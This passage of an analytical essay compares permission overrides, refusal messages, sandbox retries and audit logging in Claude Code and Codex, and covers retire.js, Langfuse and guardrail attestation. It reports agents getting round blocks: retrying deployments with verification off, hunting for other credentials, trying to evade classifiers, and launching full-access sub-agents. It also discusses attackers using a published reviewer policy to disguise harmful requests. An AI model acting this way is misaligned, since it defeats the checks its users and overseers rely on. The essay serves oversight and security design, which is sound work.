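She then tries `claude --dangerously-skip-permissions`, and Claude Code rejects the flag. Anthropic's reference entry does not include the message she would see, but *Claude Code Bypass Permissions*, a troubleshooting guide from the software vendor Kanaries, lists the error "Bypass permissions mode was disabled by settings". If that wording is right, she can't tell from it who disabled the mode, because any settings file can do so, including one of her own. She can use `/status` to check whether a managed policy is in force and where it came from.

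Codex's fallback lets permitted work continue, but a script's author could miss the notice and believe that the agent had full access. Rejecting the flag is harder to overlook but may leave the work undone. Neither product gives the agent more freedom than the policy allows.

### Tightening without notice

Codex's notice is at one end of the range of what developers see when a session does not run in the mode that a user or a settings file requested. Anthropic documents several other cases, and the developer sees something different in each.

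| Event | What the developer sees |
|---|---|
| A Codex requirement replaces the user's setting | A notice |
| An administrator turns off auto mode during a Claude Code session | The message "auto mode disabled by settings" |
| Anthropic turns off auto mode from its servers | A new session starts in Manual mode, which asks before most actions |
| A settings file requests bypass mode in a cloud session | No message; the mode menu shows the mode in use |
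| An organisation's configuration for US health-privacy law stops auto mode from being the default | A notice in the terminal, none in VS Code |

Cloud sessions run on remote machines, and the settings file may have come with someone else's project. Claude Code silently ignores the request to remove a check, which protects a developer who may never have wanted to remove it. A warning would mostly tell her about somebody else's choice, although it could also alert her that the project contained an unusual request.

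Anthropic can turn off auto mode even when the user has chosen it. If Claude Code reports that auto mode is unavailable, possible causes include an unsupported model, a settings file and a decision by Anthropic. Once the server refuses auto mode, it stays off for the rest of the session. The status bar shows the active mode, so users can see that auto mode is off even when they can't see why.

Tightening a guardrail arguably needs less disclosure than loosening one, because a stricter check does not let an unreviewed action through, and the person affected usually finds out when a prompt appears or a command fails. Anthropic already makes this distinction for remote settings. If an administrator sends settings that run shell commands or weaken the sandbox's isolation, a developer in an interactive session must approve them first, and Claude Code exits if she refuses. Sandbox credential rules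 that only deny access need no approval. The distinction is incomplete, however, because Anthropic's list of settings that need approval does not include the default permission mode, which an administrator can set to bypass mode for everyone.

But a change that looks stricter can leave the user less protected. When Anthropic turns off auto mode, the user, rather than the classifier, judges which commands are safe. If real users perform like Anthropic's testers, who caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier, a developer who moves to Manual mode without noticing will approve more dangerous commands. She might also start bypass mode to avoid the returning prompts, if her employer permits it.

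Silence also makes failures hard to diagnose. A developer whose overnight job stopped cannot tell whether to change her own settings, ask her administrator or wait for Anthropic. A colleague who later reads only the start-up script may believe the classifier reviewed actions a person approved by hand.

Tightening therefore does not need the user's consent, and in an emergency it should not wait for advance notice. The mode actually in use should still be as visible and as well recorded as it would be after a loosening, and a short message should identify who made the change. Anthropic may have a good reason to withhold details, such as a classifier flaw it has not yet fixed, but it could still tell users that Anthropic, rather than their employer, had turned the mode off.

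Anthropic offers organisations audit records of their own edits to remote settings. These records identify the account and device and refer to the old and new values. Anthropic does not describe an equivalent record of its own server-side decisions about auto mode.

### How OpenAI configures Codex for its own staff

OpenAI (2026) published parts of its internal Codex configuration in May. One requirement in it limits the sandbox to `read-only` and `workspace-write`, so staff under that policy cannot use the full-access flag. OpenAI tests different configurations for different teams and environments, so the published lines may not apply to everyone.

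OpenAI staff do not have to approve every request to leave the sandbox, because the company turns on auto-review, which lets a second agent approve a planned action after receiving it and its recent context. The published excerpt sets auto-review as an ordinary configuration value, whereas the sandbox limit is a requirement. OpenAI also lets some common commands run outside the sandbox without approval, such as those that view code changes or inspect its computing clusters. These are also override paths, but they are much narrower than full access, and each rule in the excerpt includes a written justification.

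The network policy lets Codex contact expected addresses, blocks those on a list, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Web searches use only OpenAI's stored index. OpenAI also exports Codex's logs, including users' prompts. An AI security agent uses them to investigate alerts, and human staff then review its analysis. OpenAI advises customers to be more cautious and not store prompts unless their own policy explicitly allows it.

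This is OpenAI's own account, and it includes no figures on how often staff hit the limits or obtain exceptions. It still shows that OpenAI considers the full-access flag unnecessary for at least much of its own development work, which is useful evidence for an administrator whose developers insist they cannot work without it.

### Publishing the reviewer's policy

OpenAI also publishes the automatic reviewer's default policy in Codex's open-source repository. The reviewer considers only actions that already need approval, so anything inside the sandbox proceeds without review. It checks for attempts to send data out, search for credentials, persistently weaken security or take destructive actions. It denies critical-risk actions and allows high-risk ones only if the user has sufficiently authorised them and no deny rule matches. Low- and medium-risk actions can proceed if the policy allows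 them. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run.

Publishing the policy helps the people affected by the reviewer's decisions. When the reviewer refuses a deletion, the developer can read the rules and see whether clearer authorisation would help. An administrator can find out what the default policy misses and replace the section reserved for her organisation. Outside researchers can also compare the written policy with the reviewer's behaviour.

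An attacker who plants instructions in a web page or file can also read it to learn which signs of danger the reviewer checks for, and could then try to make a harmful request seem routine. Secrecy would slow attackers but not stop them, because anyone can install Codex and experiment.

The principle of open design supports publishing the reviewer's criteria less strongly than it supports publishing the sandbox's rules. Knowing which folders are forbidden does not enable a command to write to them. The reviewer, however, is a model making a judgement, and knowing its criteria may help someone influence that judgement. The sandbox also cannot reliably contain the reviewer's mistakes, because one of the reviewer's jobs is to decide which actions may go beyond the sandbox.

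Administrators can limit the damage by forbidding the most serious commands instead of leaving them to the reviewer. They can also keep their organisation's section of the policy private. That section may name internal systems and trusted destinations, which would help an attacker more than general statements about destructive actions. The section is hard to keep secret, however, because Codex can keep managed requirements in a local file or cache on employees' machines.

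It seems better to publish the general rules and keep the local details private. Developers and administrators need the general rules to predict what the agent can do, and a determined attacker could work out many of them by experiment. Anthropic keeps its source code closed but takes a similar approach to the rules, letting any user print auto mode's default lists with a single command. Neither company's documentation compares attackers who have read the rules with those who have not, so the size of the advantage remains a matter of judgement.

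## What a blocked agent is told

Agents read about overrides, as do users, administrators and attackers. When Claude Code refuses a tool call, the refusal message enters the agent's context in place of the tool's output, and the model chooses its next action partly based on it. If the message includes a setting that would lift the block, the agent may try to change that setting itself to finish its task, instead of leaving the decision to the user.

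### What a refusal contains

In Claude Code's auto mode, a blocked agent usually learns only the name of the rule that the classifier matched, such as "Data Exfiltration", and not how the block can be lifted. The user gets a notification and, according to Anthropic, can open a list of recent denials, read the full command and mark it for another try. Claude Code then sends the agent a message that it may retry that call.

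Anthropic's engineers wrote in March that the refusal also includes an instruction to look for a safer path and not to route around the block. They call this "deny-and-continue". If the classifier blocks a harmless command, the agent usually loses one attempt and finds another way, so the mistake does not end an overnight run.

Codex gives its agent more detail. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide to the automatic reviewer in Codex, the agent receives the reviewer's reasons and a warning not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround or indirect means. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative; otherwise it must stop and ask the user. Codex reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. Without that distinction, an agent might abandon a harmless step because the reviewer was slow.

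Detailed reasons are probably riskier in Codex than they would be in Claude Code, because Codex's reviewer can read the agent's response to them. Anthropic's classifier never sees the agent's explanations, while OpenAI's reviewer sees the updates the agent has shown the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. An agent given the reviewer's reasons can supply a missing fact, but it can also present the same request more persuasively. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI monitors for attempts to game the reviewer, but does not report how often it finds any.

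### Telling the agent how to comply

For some deletion commands, Claude Code gives the agent exact instructions for rewriting the command to pass the check. These commands often hold the target folder in a variable, a name that the shell replaces with a value when it runs the command. If the variable is empty, a command meant to clear one folder can target the root of the file system instead. Anthropic recommends writing out the path or, in some cases, adding a guard that makes the shell stop with an error when the variable is empty. If another program supplies the path, the prompt has instructions to run that program first and then delete the literal paths it prints.

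The agent has learned how to pass the check without turning it off. Replacing the variable with a written-out path removes the danger of an empty variable and lets the remaining checks examine what the command would delete. An agent that wrote out `/data` would still trigger the prompt for critical paths. But if it wrote out a subfolder of the project, nothing in bypass mode would confirm that it had chosen the right one.

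Auto mode has a similar rule. If a command force-deletes a whole folder named only by a variable, the classifier blocks it when it cannot determine from the conversation which folder the variable refers to. The classifier allows the deletion once the user names the exact path or the agent repeats the command with the path written out.

This kind of explanation works when a command is blocked because of its form or because information is missing. If nobody authorised a production deployment, rewording the command would not make it acceptable, so it is more useful to tell the agent to ask the user.

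### What counts as the user's approval

A user can lift many of auto mode's blocks by telling the agent to go ahead, if she is specific enough. For a force push, which can overwrite the history of a shared code repository, Anthropic requires her to name the branch, so "You can force-push" has no effect. Her approval covers one action unless she says it is a standing permission.

Restrictions are easier to impose than to lift. If a user tells the agent to wait until she has reviewed something, the restriction stays in force until she lifts it in a later message. The agent's own conclusion that she has finished reviewing does not lift it.

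Anthropic divides the classifier's block rules into soft and hard rules. A user's specific approval can override the soft rules, which cover force pushes, production deployments and attempts to bypass auto mode itself. It cannot override the hard rules. By default, these cover sending sensitive data out, and organisations can add their own. To run an action that a hard rule blocks, users have to leave auto mode and answer the permission prompt themselves.

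In Codex, the user can approve a denied action by picking it from a list of up to ten recent denials. OpenAI limits the approval to one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer examines the action again. The reviewer considers the user's approval but can still refuse if the policy does not let users override that type of denial.

Because approval has to come from the user, an agent gains little by learning how approval works. At most, it can ask her a more precise question, so that she knows what she is agreeing to. A request to force-push a named branch, for example, is easier to judge than a request to tidy up. The decision still depends on her attention, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that people approve too readily after answering many prompts.

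### The sandbox retry

Claude Code also has an override that the agent can request. The sandbox is off by default. If a user has turned it on and it blocks a connection, Claude Code names the denied host in the command's result. The agent may then ask to run the command again outside the sandbox by setting the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter.

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the retry exists because some tools do not work in the sandbox. Without it, either the task would fail or the user would have to turn the sandbox off, which would expose the machine to every later command as well as the one being retried.

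In an interactive terminal session, the permission mode determines who approves the retry.

| Permission mode | What happens to the retry |
|---|---|
| Manual, or the mode that accepts file edits | The user gets a prompt labelled "unsandboxed" |
| Auto mode | The classifier reviews the command |
| `dontAsk`, which refuses any call that would need a prompt | Claude Code denies the retry |
| Bypass mode | The command runs without a prompt |

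Anthropic warns that an allow rule matching a command also approves its retry outside the sandbox. A developer who clicked "always allow" for a download tool may have been thinking only of sandboxed downloads, but her rule also covers unsandboxed ones. She can add an ask rule for the parameter that disables the sandbox, which restores the prompt for retried shell commands even in auto mode and bypass mode.

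Strict sandbox mode turns off the retry. Claude Code then ignores the parameter, and the agent's commands stay inside the sandbox unless the user or an administrator has exempted them. If an administrator imposes strict mode, Claude Code also ignores project settings that would loosen the sandbox. Strict mode does not cover failures to start the sandbox. In that case, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox by default, but a separate setting makes it exit instead.

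In strict mode, some work fails until a person steps in. Often the user can add one folder or host to the permitted list instead of lifting the sandbox. To do that, she needs to know what the sandbox blocked, so the name of the denied host is still useful in strict mode. The agent can report it to her but cannot act on it alone.

### Keeping the agent away from the controls

According to Anthropic, Claude Code enforces permission rules outside the model, and prompt instructions change only what the model tries to do. An agent that has read about an override therefore still needs a way to use it, and Anthropic has blocked several of those ways.

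The classifier's default block list covers commands with flags that turn off a safety guard. It also covers launching unsupervised agents, including other companies' agents, and sending keystrokes to Claude Code's own terminal window, because Anthropic treats that as the agent changing its own permissions or oversight. The agent may read the transcripts of its sessions but may not write to them. If it could write to them, they would be poor evidence of what the user had approved or what the agent had done.

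The ban on launching unsupervised agents addresses a permission that people do grant. OpenAI found a file among its staff's Codex settings that always allowed the agent to start another Codex session with the full-access flag. Trębacz and colleagues call this their "favorite discovery".

Claude Code also protects its settings files, the user's shell start-up files, and the stored copy of an organisation's remote policy. A user's allow rules cannot approve changes to these files in advance, and auto mode sends most such changes to the classifier. Bypass mode generally skips this protection. The classifier does not take its rules from a project's settings files, because Anthropic wants to prevent a downloaded project or a build step from adding exceptions.

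Some overrides, such as the variable that removes the deletion prompt and several narrower ones, work only if a person sets them before the session starts, so the agent cannot use them to loosen its own restrictions. However, Anthropic notes that helper agents inherit bypass mode if the main session is using it.

These protections differ in strength. The block list depends on a model's judgement, so it is subject to auto mode's error rate and gives no protection in bypass mode. The protection from reading a variable only at launch does not depend on the classifier recognising a dangerous request, so Anthropic can publish the variable's name at little risk from the running agent. Publishing an override is riskier when only the agent's restraint or a classifier's judgement prevents the agent from using it.

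### Whether explanations help agents finish

Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Guardian Agent Bench* that corrective messages can help an agent complete its task. Their benchmark, GuardianAgentBench, contains 580 scenarios in which an agent uses simulated tools for office work such as managing calendars, answering email and serving customers. In 182 of them, the tools return problematic output, such as an error, incomplete data or planted instructions.

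The researchers added three guardrails, which check whether a tool call has valid arguments, whether the agent has skipped a tool it needs, and whether the call is relevant. Together they pass the call, block it, or return corrective feedback, such as a message that a user ID is missing. The agent can revise its plan and retry up to twice. If the problem remains, the system blocks the call permanently, alerts a person and sends them the full history of the interaction.

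Without the guardrails, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 scenarios on one software framework. With them, it completed 30 of those (19.9%). The guardrails wrongly blocked two of the 429 scenarios it had completed without them (0.5%). Across six models, they raised overall scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points. Safety instructions in the system prompt changed the scores of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro by less than half a point each.

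Naik and colleagues compared their guardrails with no defence and with these written instructions. They did not run the same checks with the feedback withheld, so their results don't show how much of any benefit came from the explanation and how much from stopping a bad call. They also used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to help build the scenarios, run the guardrails and grade the results. Its grades agreed with human judgements in 56 of 60 sampled cases, but it may still miss the same errors as the guardrails.

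The benchmark also tests a case where explaining a block is easy to justify. Its guardrails catch mistakes in tool use, such as a missing user ID. The agent gains nothing by resisting a message about such a mistake, and the message reveals no override. The results therefore support telling an agent how to correct a faulty call, but they provide little evidence on whether to tell it how to lift a security block.

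OpenAI's experience with Codex is closer to that situation. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex goes on to find an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, the reviewer examined 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. OpenAI did not report how often Codex would have recovered from a denial without reasons, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the explanation either.

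### Agents that work around a block

Agents sometimes try to get around an obstacle. Anthropic's engineers based their examples of what auto mode should block on an internal incident log. In one incident, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with verification turned off. In another, an agent got a login error and searched for other credentials without asking permission. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager, meaning that the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would approve.

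In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's testing and risks, Anthropic reports that internal monitoring sometimes caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, less often, trying to gain illegitimate access to a service. Anthropic found such attempts in less than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, about the same share as for Claude Mythos 5, and found that they were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at any independent goal. In the summary of the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic gives no figure but states that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals.

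*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports similar rates. It lists attempts to circumvent restrictions and attempts to give helper agents more permissions at under 0.01% of completions each.

These rates are low partly because Anthropic counted attempts per completion, or model response, and most responses never run into a block. In OpenAI's sample, the reviewer denied seven actions in 10,000. If blocks were equally rare in Anthropic's monitoring, one attempted workaround in 10,000 completions would amount to about one for every seven blocks. This is not an estimate, because the companies count different things, but it shows that attempted workarounds could be rare per completion and still follow a substantial share of blocks. Anthropic's rates also exclude any attempts its monitoring missed.

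Training may contribute to the problem. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a model that OpenAI trained to work for long periods, which came to treat the limits of its environment as something to get past. Trębacz and colleagues also see this pressure in ordinary use, where an agent that OpenAI has optimised to complete tasks may treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle".

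### How much to explain

If agents work around blocks mainly to finish their tasks, they should do so less often when the refusal points to a permitted way of finishing. A bare refusal doesn't tell the agent whether the problem was the command, its target or its destination. The agent may then give up on work it could have completed safely, or try one variation after another, giving a classifier more chances to make a mistake.

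Limits on repeated refusals reduce that risk. OpenAI ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks, but nobody may be available during an unattended run. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code would end such a run. According to its November documentation, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working. This lets the rest of an overnight job continue, but it also lets a persistent agent keep looking for another way around the block.

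The argument for telling a blocked agent less is strongest when the explanation would name an override the agent could use. An agent is probably more likely to use an override named in the refusal than one it has to look up. Omitting the name does not keep it secret, since the documentation is public and many agents can search the web. The user loses little from the omission as long as her own screen shows what would lift the block.

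For the developer who wants to free disk space overnight, the best message depends on why Claude Code blocked the deletion. If the target was unclear, telling the agent to write out the path could let it finish safely. If the target was `/data`, Claude Code should tell the agent to leave the directory alone, continue with the rest of the task and report what it skipped. The developer can decide in the morning whether to delete the directory herself.

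Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a direct test of how refusals should be worded. Such a test would block the same actions each time but vary the message, giving agents a rule name alone, a safe alternative, or full instructions for the override. It would need to count workarounds and repeated attempts as well as completed tasks, because a message might increase completed tasks by showing agents how to remove the check.

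## Langfuse, retire.js and the recording of automatic approvals

Downstream readers see only the log or report, not the status bar or the permission prompt. If it doesn't record an override, they will mistake an unchecked run for a checked one. Two open-source projects, the vulnerability scanner retire.js and the monitoring platform Langfuse, had overrides that went unrecorded. Both projects now record these overrides but still allow them.

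### A scan without the certificate check

The scanner retire.js finds JavaScript libraries with known security flaws by checking them against a list it downloads from a server. It normally checks the server's certificate to confirm that the list comes from the right place, but the `--insecure` flag turns this check off. An attacker who controls the network could then send a list with some flaws removed, and the scanner would not report them. An AI agent's log can have the same gap, although no agent is involved here.

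The flag has a reasonable purpose. GitLab's *Add support for self signed or insecure certs*, a proposed change to its own scanning service, was meant to let customers fetch the list from servers whose certificates no outside authority had signed. GitLab modified retire.js to accept the flag, and the project adopted the change in version 2.2.0. That version also added `--cacert`, which keeps the check on but trusts one additional certificate.

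Retire.js' *Changelog* mentions both options, so the override was disclosed. But the scanner's reports did not mention it, either in plain JSON or in CycloneDX, a standard format for listing software components. Two scans of the same files, one with the certificate check and one without, produced identical reports.

Issue 615 in the project's public tracker raised the problem. The maintainer did not accept the complaint about the flag itself, which was an intentional feature, but did accept the narrower complaint that two different runs gave the same output. In version 5.5.0, the report began to include the addresses of the lists used in the scan. This only partly fixed the problem, because without the certificate check the scanner cannot confirm that the data came from the reported address. Version 5.6.0 added an entry stating that the scanner had ignored certificate errors.

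The entry appears only when someone has used the flag. If it is missing from a report produced by version 5.6.0 or later, the check was on, but in an older report its absence doesn't show whether the check was on or off. A reader therefore has to know which version produced the report. Writing the entry every time, with a value of true or false, would have avoided this problem and added only one line.

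### Why the notice went into the report

The maintainer put the notice in the JSON and CycloneDX reports and did not change the console output. The person at the console already knows about the flag, having typed it, but the report may go to a security team or a customer who has never seen the command.

This reasoning is sound when the operator chose the flag. But in GitLab's scanner, an environment variable sets the flag, so a developer can start a scan without knowing that a colleague turned the check off months ago. That developer needs the notice as much as the customer does, even though she is at the console.

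The security company GitGuardian had a different problem with its scanner, ggshield. According to a security advisory published by Openwall (2025), ggshield's `--allow-self-signed` flag had a misleading name, and users could turn off certificate checks by accident. GitGuardian deprecated the flag, added one called `--insecure`, and made ggshield display prominent warnings while the checks are off. An on-screen warning makes sense there because the operator may not have understood the flag she typed. A project that cannot tell who will set its flags probably needs both the warning and the entry in the report.

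### Tool calls that Langfuse approved automatically

Langfuse records what applications built on language models do, so that developers can trace a fault to the step that caused it. It also has a built-in agent that calls tools. One function in that agent approved a call without asking a person if the call matched a prefix or an allowlist, or if a policy for the user's role permitted it. The function logged none of these decisions, so a developer could find the tool call in the trace but not the reason it had run.

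Langfuse pull request 16372 recorded an approval source for every tool call in the call's span, the trace entry for a single operation. The source can be a person's approval, an authorisation given in the conversation, or an automatic approval by policy. Langfuse's maintainers approved and merged the change within nineteen minutes and released it in version 4.18.0.

The following invented trace shows the kind of difference this makes. Before the fix, an agent that tidies a project might leave these three lines:

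```
14:02:07  list_directory    /project/old-data  ok
14:02:31  export_summary    /project/old-data  ok
14:02:33  delete_directory  /project/old-data  ok
```

After the fix, the same actions would look like this:

```
14:02:07  list_directory    /project/old-data  ok  approval=conversation
14:02:31  export_summary    /project/old-data  ok  approval=person
14:02:33  delete_directory  /project/old-data  ok  approval=policy
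```

Someone reading the first trace could easily assume a person had confirmed the deletion. The second trace shows that a person approved only the summary and a policy approved the deletion two seconds later.

The directory is gone in both traces. Neither fix made the software stricter. Langfuse's agent still approves the same calls automatically, and retire.js still skips the certificate check when someone asks it to. That probably explains why the maintainers accepted the fixes so readily, since nobody had to show the override was a bad idea or find another way to do the work that depended on it. A forged list of flaws is as dangerous in version 5.6.0 as it was before, but a customer can now reject the report or ask for another scan.

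### Comparing two runs

The argument that succeeded with retire.js works as a general test for silent overrides. A developer runs the system once with the override and once without it, keeps everything else the same, and compares what the downstream reader would receive. She ignores anything she only saw on her own screen or remembers, because the reader has no access to it, and details that vary between any two runs, such as timestamps and random identifiers. If nothing else differs, the reader cannot detect the override.

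The test needs care with an agent because the language model may choose different actions the second time, and the logs would then differ for reasons unrelated to the override. A better method is to pass one recorded tool call through the permission check twice, first with a person approving it and then with a rule.

The developer should also check the comparison, for example by including two runs whose output should differ, such as scans of different folders. If her script reports those as identical too, it is not comparing what she thinks it is.

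A log entry should name any override, so that readers don't have to infer it from other differences between entries. A call that waited for a person usually takes longer than one that a rule approved, so the two entries may show different durations. But a slow command looks much like a slow human response in a log.

An administrator who receives every event may be able to identify an automatic approval, while an auditor who receives a monthly summary covering the same run cannot. A log that passes could still be false if someone has altered the program that writes it. Attestation addresses this problem.

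### What a useful record contains

A reader investigating the deleted directory would want the log to show the action, the verdict, the decision source, the mode, the person and the time. Claude Code and Codex can both export such records through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending logs and measurements to a monitoring system. The table compares the September 2026 version of *Monitoring*, Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's telemetry, with OpenAI's description of Codex from May.

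| Field | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Tool name; the command itself only if someone turns on tool details | Tool result with a snippet of the output |
| Verdict | Accept or reject | Approved or denied |
| Decision source | One of six values | Configuration or user |
| Mode | An event for each change of mode | Sandbox and approval policy when a conversation starts |
| Person | Email address and account, if the user signed in with a Claude account | Not among the tags OpenAI lists |
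| Time | Timestamp on every event | Duration of requests and tool calls |

Neither company exports anything by default. After an administrator turns on telemetry, Claude Code still redacts the user's prompts and omits the text of shell commands. The entry for the deletion would then show that the agent used its shell tool and that Claude Code accepted the call automatically, but not that the command deleted anything. Turning on tool details adds the command and the parameter an agent uses to ask to leave the sandbox. Without those details, a reader cannot see that override either.

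These defaults are reasonable because commands can contain passwords, and prompts can contain source code or personal information. An organisation that wants to investigate deletions has to collect and protect some of this material. European law also limits how closely employers may monitor their staff.

The "person" field has a different weakness. Claude Code attributes an action to the developer who started the session. If her colleague's start-up script turned on bypass mode, the log still has only her name beside the deletion. If she uses an API key or reaches Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, the log has only a session number and a random identifier for her installation, unless the administrator adds a name. It would be fairer to record the person who ran the agent and the person who set the override in separate fields.

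### What "config" can mean

Claude Code's decision source separates automatic approvals from human ones, at least in interactive sessions. The source is `user_temporary` if the user clicks "Yes" and `user_permanent` if they choose not to be asked again. There is another value for when the user refuses the prompt and one for when they dismiss it. `hook` means one of the operator's own programs decided, and nearly all other decisions are recorded as `config`.

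According to Anthropic, Claude Code uses that last value for decisions based on project settings, personal allow and deny rules, managed policy, launch flags, the active permission mode and permission the user gave earlier in the session, as well as for tools that are inherently safe. The event does not indicate which of these applied, so a harmless file read and the deletion of a directory in bypass mode can have the same source.

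Claude Code would pass the comparison test for distinguishing a click from a rule, but not for distinguishing an allow rule from bypass mode, because it records both as `config`. It also has no separate value for auto mode's classifier, whose approvals presumably appear as `config` too. If so, a reader could not tell whether a second model had reviewed the deletion. Codex has only two sources, and OpenAI's short description does not make clear which of them covers its automatic reviewer.

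The values that indicate a human decision can also be misleading. In unattended runs, which developers start with the `-p` option, Claude Code records `user_permanent` both when the user makes the choice and whenever the stored rule later applies. An entry can therefore appear to show a new decision by the user when Claude Code was applying a rule saved earlier. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code also recorded some failed permission requests as `user_reject`, although no user had rejected anything. It now records those failures as `config`.

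In *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*, Niemi describes how security staff at Elastic, a monitoring software company, use these values to look for people who automatically approve risky kinds of tools. His table explains `user_permanent` as a click on "always allow". That is right for interactive sessions, but an analyst who applied it to unattended runs would attribute approvals to people who were not present.

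Elastic can also match the agent's log with a separate record of activity on the machine, such as the programs that started and the files they wrote. If the machine's record shows a deletion missing from the agent's log, investigators know to look further, but the machine's record won't show who approved the deletion.

### Recording the mode

A mode field would resolve much of the ambiguity in `config`. Claude Code emits a `permission_mode_changed` event that records the old mode, the new mode and usually the cause, such as a keyboard shortcut or the end of plan mode. If a developer switches to bypass mode at 2 p.m., a reader can infer that later automatic approvals probably came from that mode.

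However, the event records only changes of permission mode, so it does not appear in the log of a session that starts in bypass mode and stays there. Anthropic's list of session-start attributes does not include the permission mode either, so the log may contain only a series of `config` entries. If the user later switches to another mode, the event will record bypass mode as the old one, and a reader can reconstruct what happened.

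Codex does roughly the opposite. It records the sandbox and approval policy at the start of each conversation, so a reader can identify a run with full access from its first event. OpenAI advises organisations to review events for changes to these settings, but its list of representative events does not include one for a change in the middle of a conversation. A complete record would include the starting mode and every change. This would require little extra logging, since most sessions would need only one entry.

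A log that records only people's answers will miss approvals made without asking. Anthropic announced on 4 November 2026 that Claude Code now records the user's answer when it asks whether to turn on mods, which are extensions that Claude writes during a session. On 9 November, the company changed auto mode and bypass mode to turn on such mods without asking, so there is no answer to record in those modes. The program therefore also needs to write a log entry when it skips the question.

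### Gaps in unattended runs

Issue 26059 in Claude Code's public repository reported that the event for permission decisions was missing from unattended (`-p`) runs, where the log matters most. Anthropic's September documentation describes which decision sources the event contains in these runs, which suggests the event is now recorded. The documentation does not confirm a fix, so an administrator who relies on the event should check for it in a short unattended run.

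If it is missing, the event for a completed tool call has its own field for the decision source. That would be enough to investigate the deleted directory, but it would not help with a command that Claude Code refused, because a refused command never produces a result.

Logs can also fail to leave the machine. OpenAI warns that Codex cannot reach an organisation's log collector if network access is off, which is the default, so the administrator has to permit the collector's address to keep the record. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring* page for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, an organisation's network restrictions silently drop the events if the collector is not on the list of permitted addresses. The security team then cannot tell whether events were dropped or nobody used the agent.

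The developer may also be able to turn off the log. Administrators can use managed settings to fix the address to which Claude Code sends its events, but a developer's own setting can still disable the export unless the administrator has fixed that setting too. Administrators could easily forget to do this, and the organisation would then have no record of events from a developer who opted out.

Niemi wrote that Cowork's exports include prompts and tool details by default, but Anthropic's June 2026 documentation states that Cowork exports only metadata unless an administrator asks for more. The product may have changed between the two accounts. Inspecting a real exported event is a better way to check than reading the documentation.

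### One record per action or one per session

We can use a rough estimate to judge the objection that logging every override produces too much noise. Suppose a company has 200 developers who each run five agent sessions a day, and the agent makes 150 tool calls per session. These numbers are plausible for a company that uses coding agents heavily.

One record per action gives 150,000 records a day, and one per session gives 1,000. At a kilobyte each, the action records take up 150 megabytes a day, or about 38 gigabytes over 250 working days, which costs little to store. But at five seconds per record, reading a day's action records would take 208 hours, enough to occupy 26 people full-time. If a quarter of the sessions started in bypass mode, one person could read just those 250 session records in about 21 minutes.

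So the objection is valid for reading the approvals but is a weak argument against recording them. A single entry per session would show that the session ran in bypass mode, which may be all the reader needs at first because bypass mode applies to the whole session. But allow rules apply to individual calls. If a person approved 140 actions in a session and a rule approved ten, a single entry cannot show whether the person or the rule approved the deletion.

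It seems best to store one record per action and read one per session, consulting the detailed log when something has gone wrong. A program can also select actions that deserve attention sooner. If Codex's automatic reviewer examined and denied the same proportions of actions here as in OpenAI's sample, it would examine 10,800 a day, which would take 15 hours to read, and deny 105, which would take about nine minutes. The selection has to be narrow to be useful, and it will then miss whatever the selecting program fails to recognise.

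None of this ensures that anyone reads the log, and hospitals that record emergency access to patient files have found that such records often go unread. Statistics take less effort to review than individual records. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a governance framework in which an agent has to refer high-impact actions to a person. The system records each decision to approve, modify or deny an action in a cryptographically protected log, and the organisation monitors how often the agent refers actions and how often people override it.

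"Override" there most likely means that a person overrules the agent, not that a guardrail fails to apply. But the same method would work for automatic approvals if each record included the source of the approval. If rules normally approve 80% of a team's shell commands and the figure rises to 99% in a week, the administrator has reason to check whether somebody added a broad allow rule or put a flag in a shared script. Khan and colleagues also want organisations to keep every version of the policy, which would help her find what changed.

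She would need to calculate the rate separately for different kinds of action, because safe file reads make up much of an agent's work and would keep the overall share of automatic approvals high whatever the developers did. She would also need to look at how people approve the rest. With tracing turned on, Claude Code records how long it waited for each permission decision. A team whose members approve deletions in half a second may be doing very little review, even with no override in its settings.

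## Proof that a guardrail ran

The fixes to retire.js and Langfuse help only readers who trust whoever runs the software, since an operator can falsify the log to hide an override. People who use an agent on somebody else's server have even less evidence, because they usually see only its replies. Sahara AI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a hypothetical investment assistant whose maker advertises fact-checked answers but has silently turned off the fact-checker, and its users have no way to find out.

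In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (March 2026), Jin, Duan and colleagues proposed that developers run the guardrail inside protected hardware, which signs a statement identifying the code that handled a response. This is a form of attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware that a particular program ran unmodified. Users can check the statement without seeing the developer's private prompts.

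### From measurement to verification

The hardware is a trusted execution environment, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Phones use such environments for biometric login, and cloud companies rent them out. The isolated area is called an enclave. The proof takes six steps:

1. The developer combines the guardrail and its settings into a wrapper program and publishes the source code. Everything that enters or leaves the agent, including its tool calls, passes through the wrapper.
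2. The enclave loads the wrapper, and the platform computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone changes the program. This hash is the measurement.
3. The developer loads the agent itself. The platform does not measure it, so its prompts stay private.
4. A user sends a message. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the guardrail and hashes the message together with the response.
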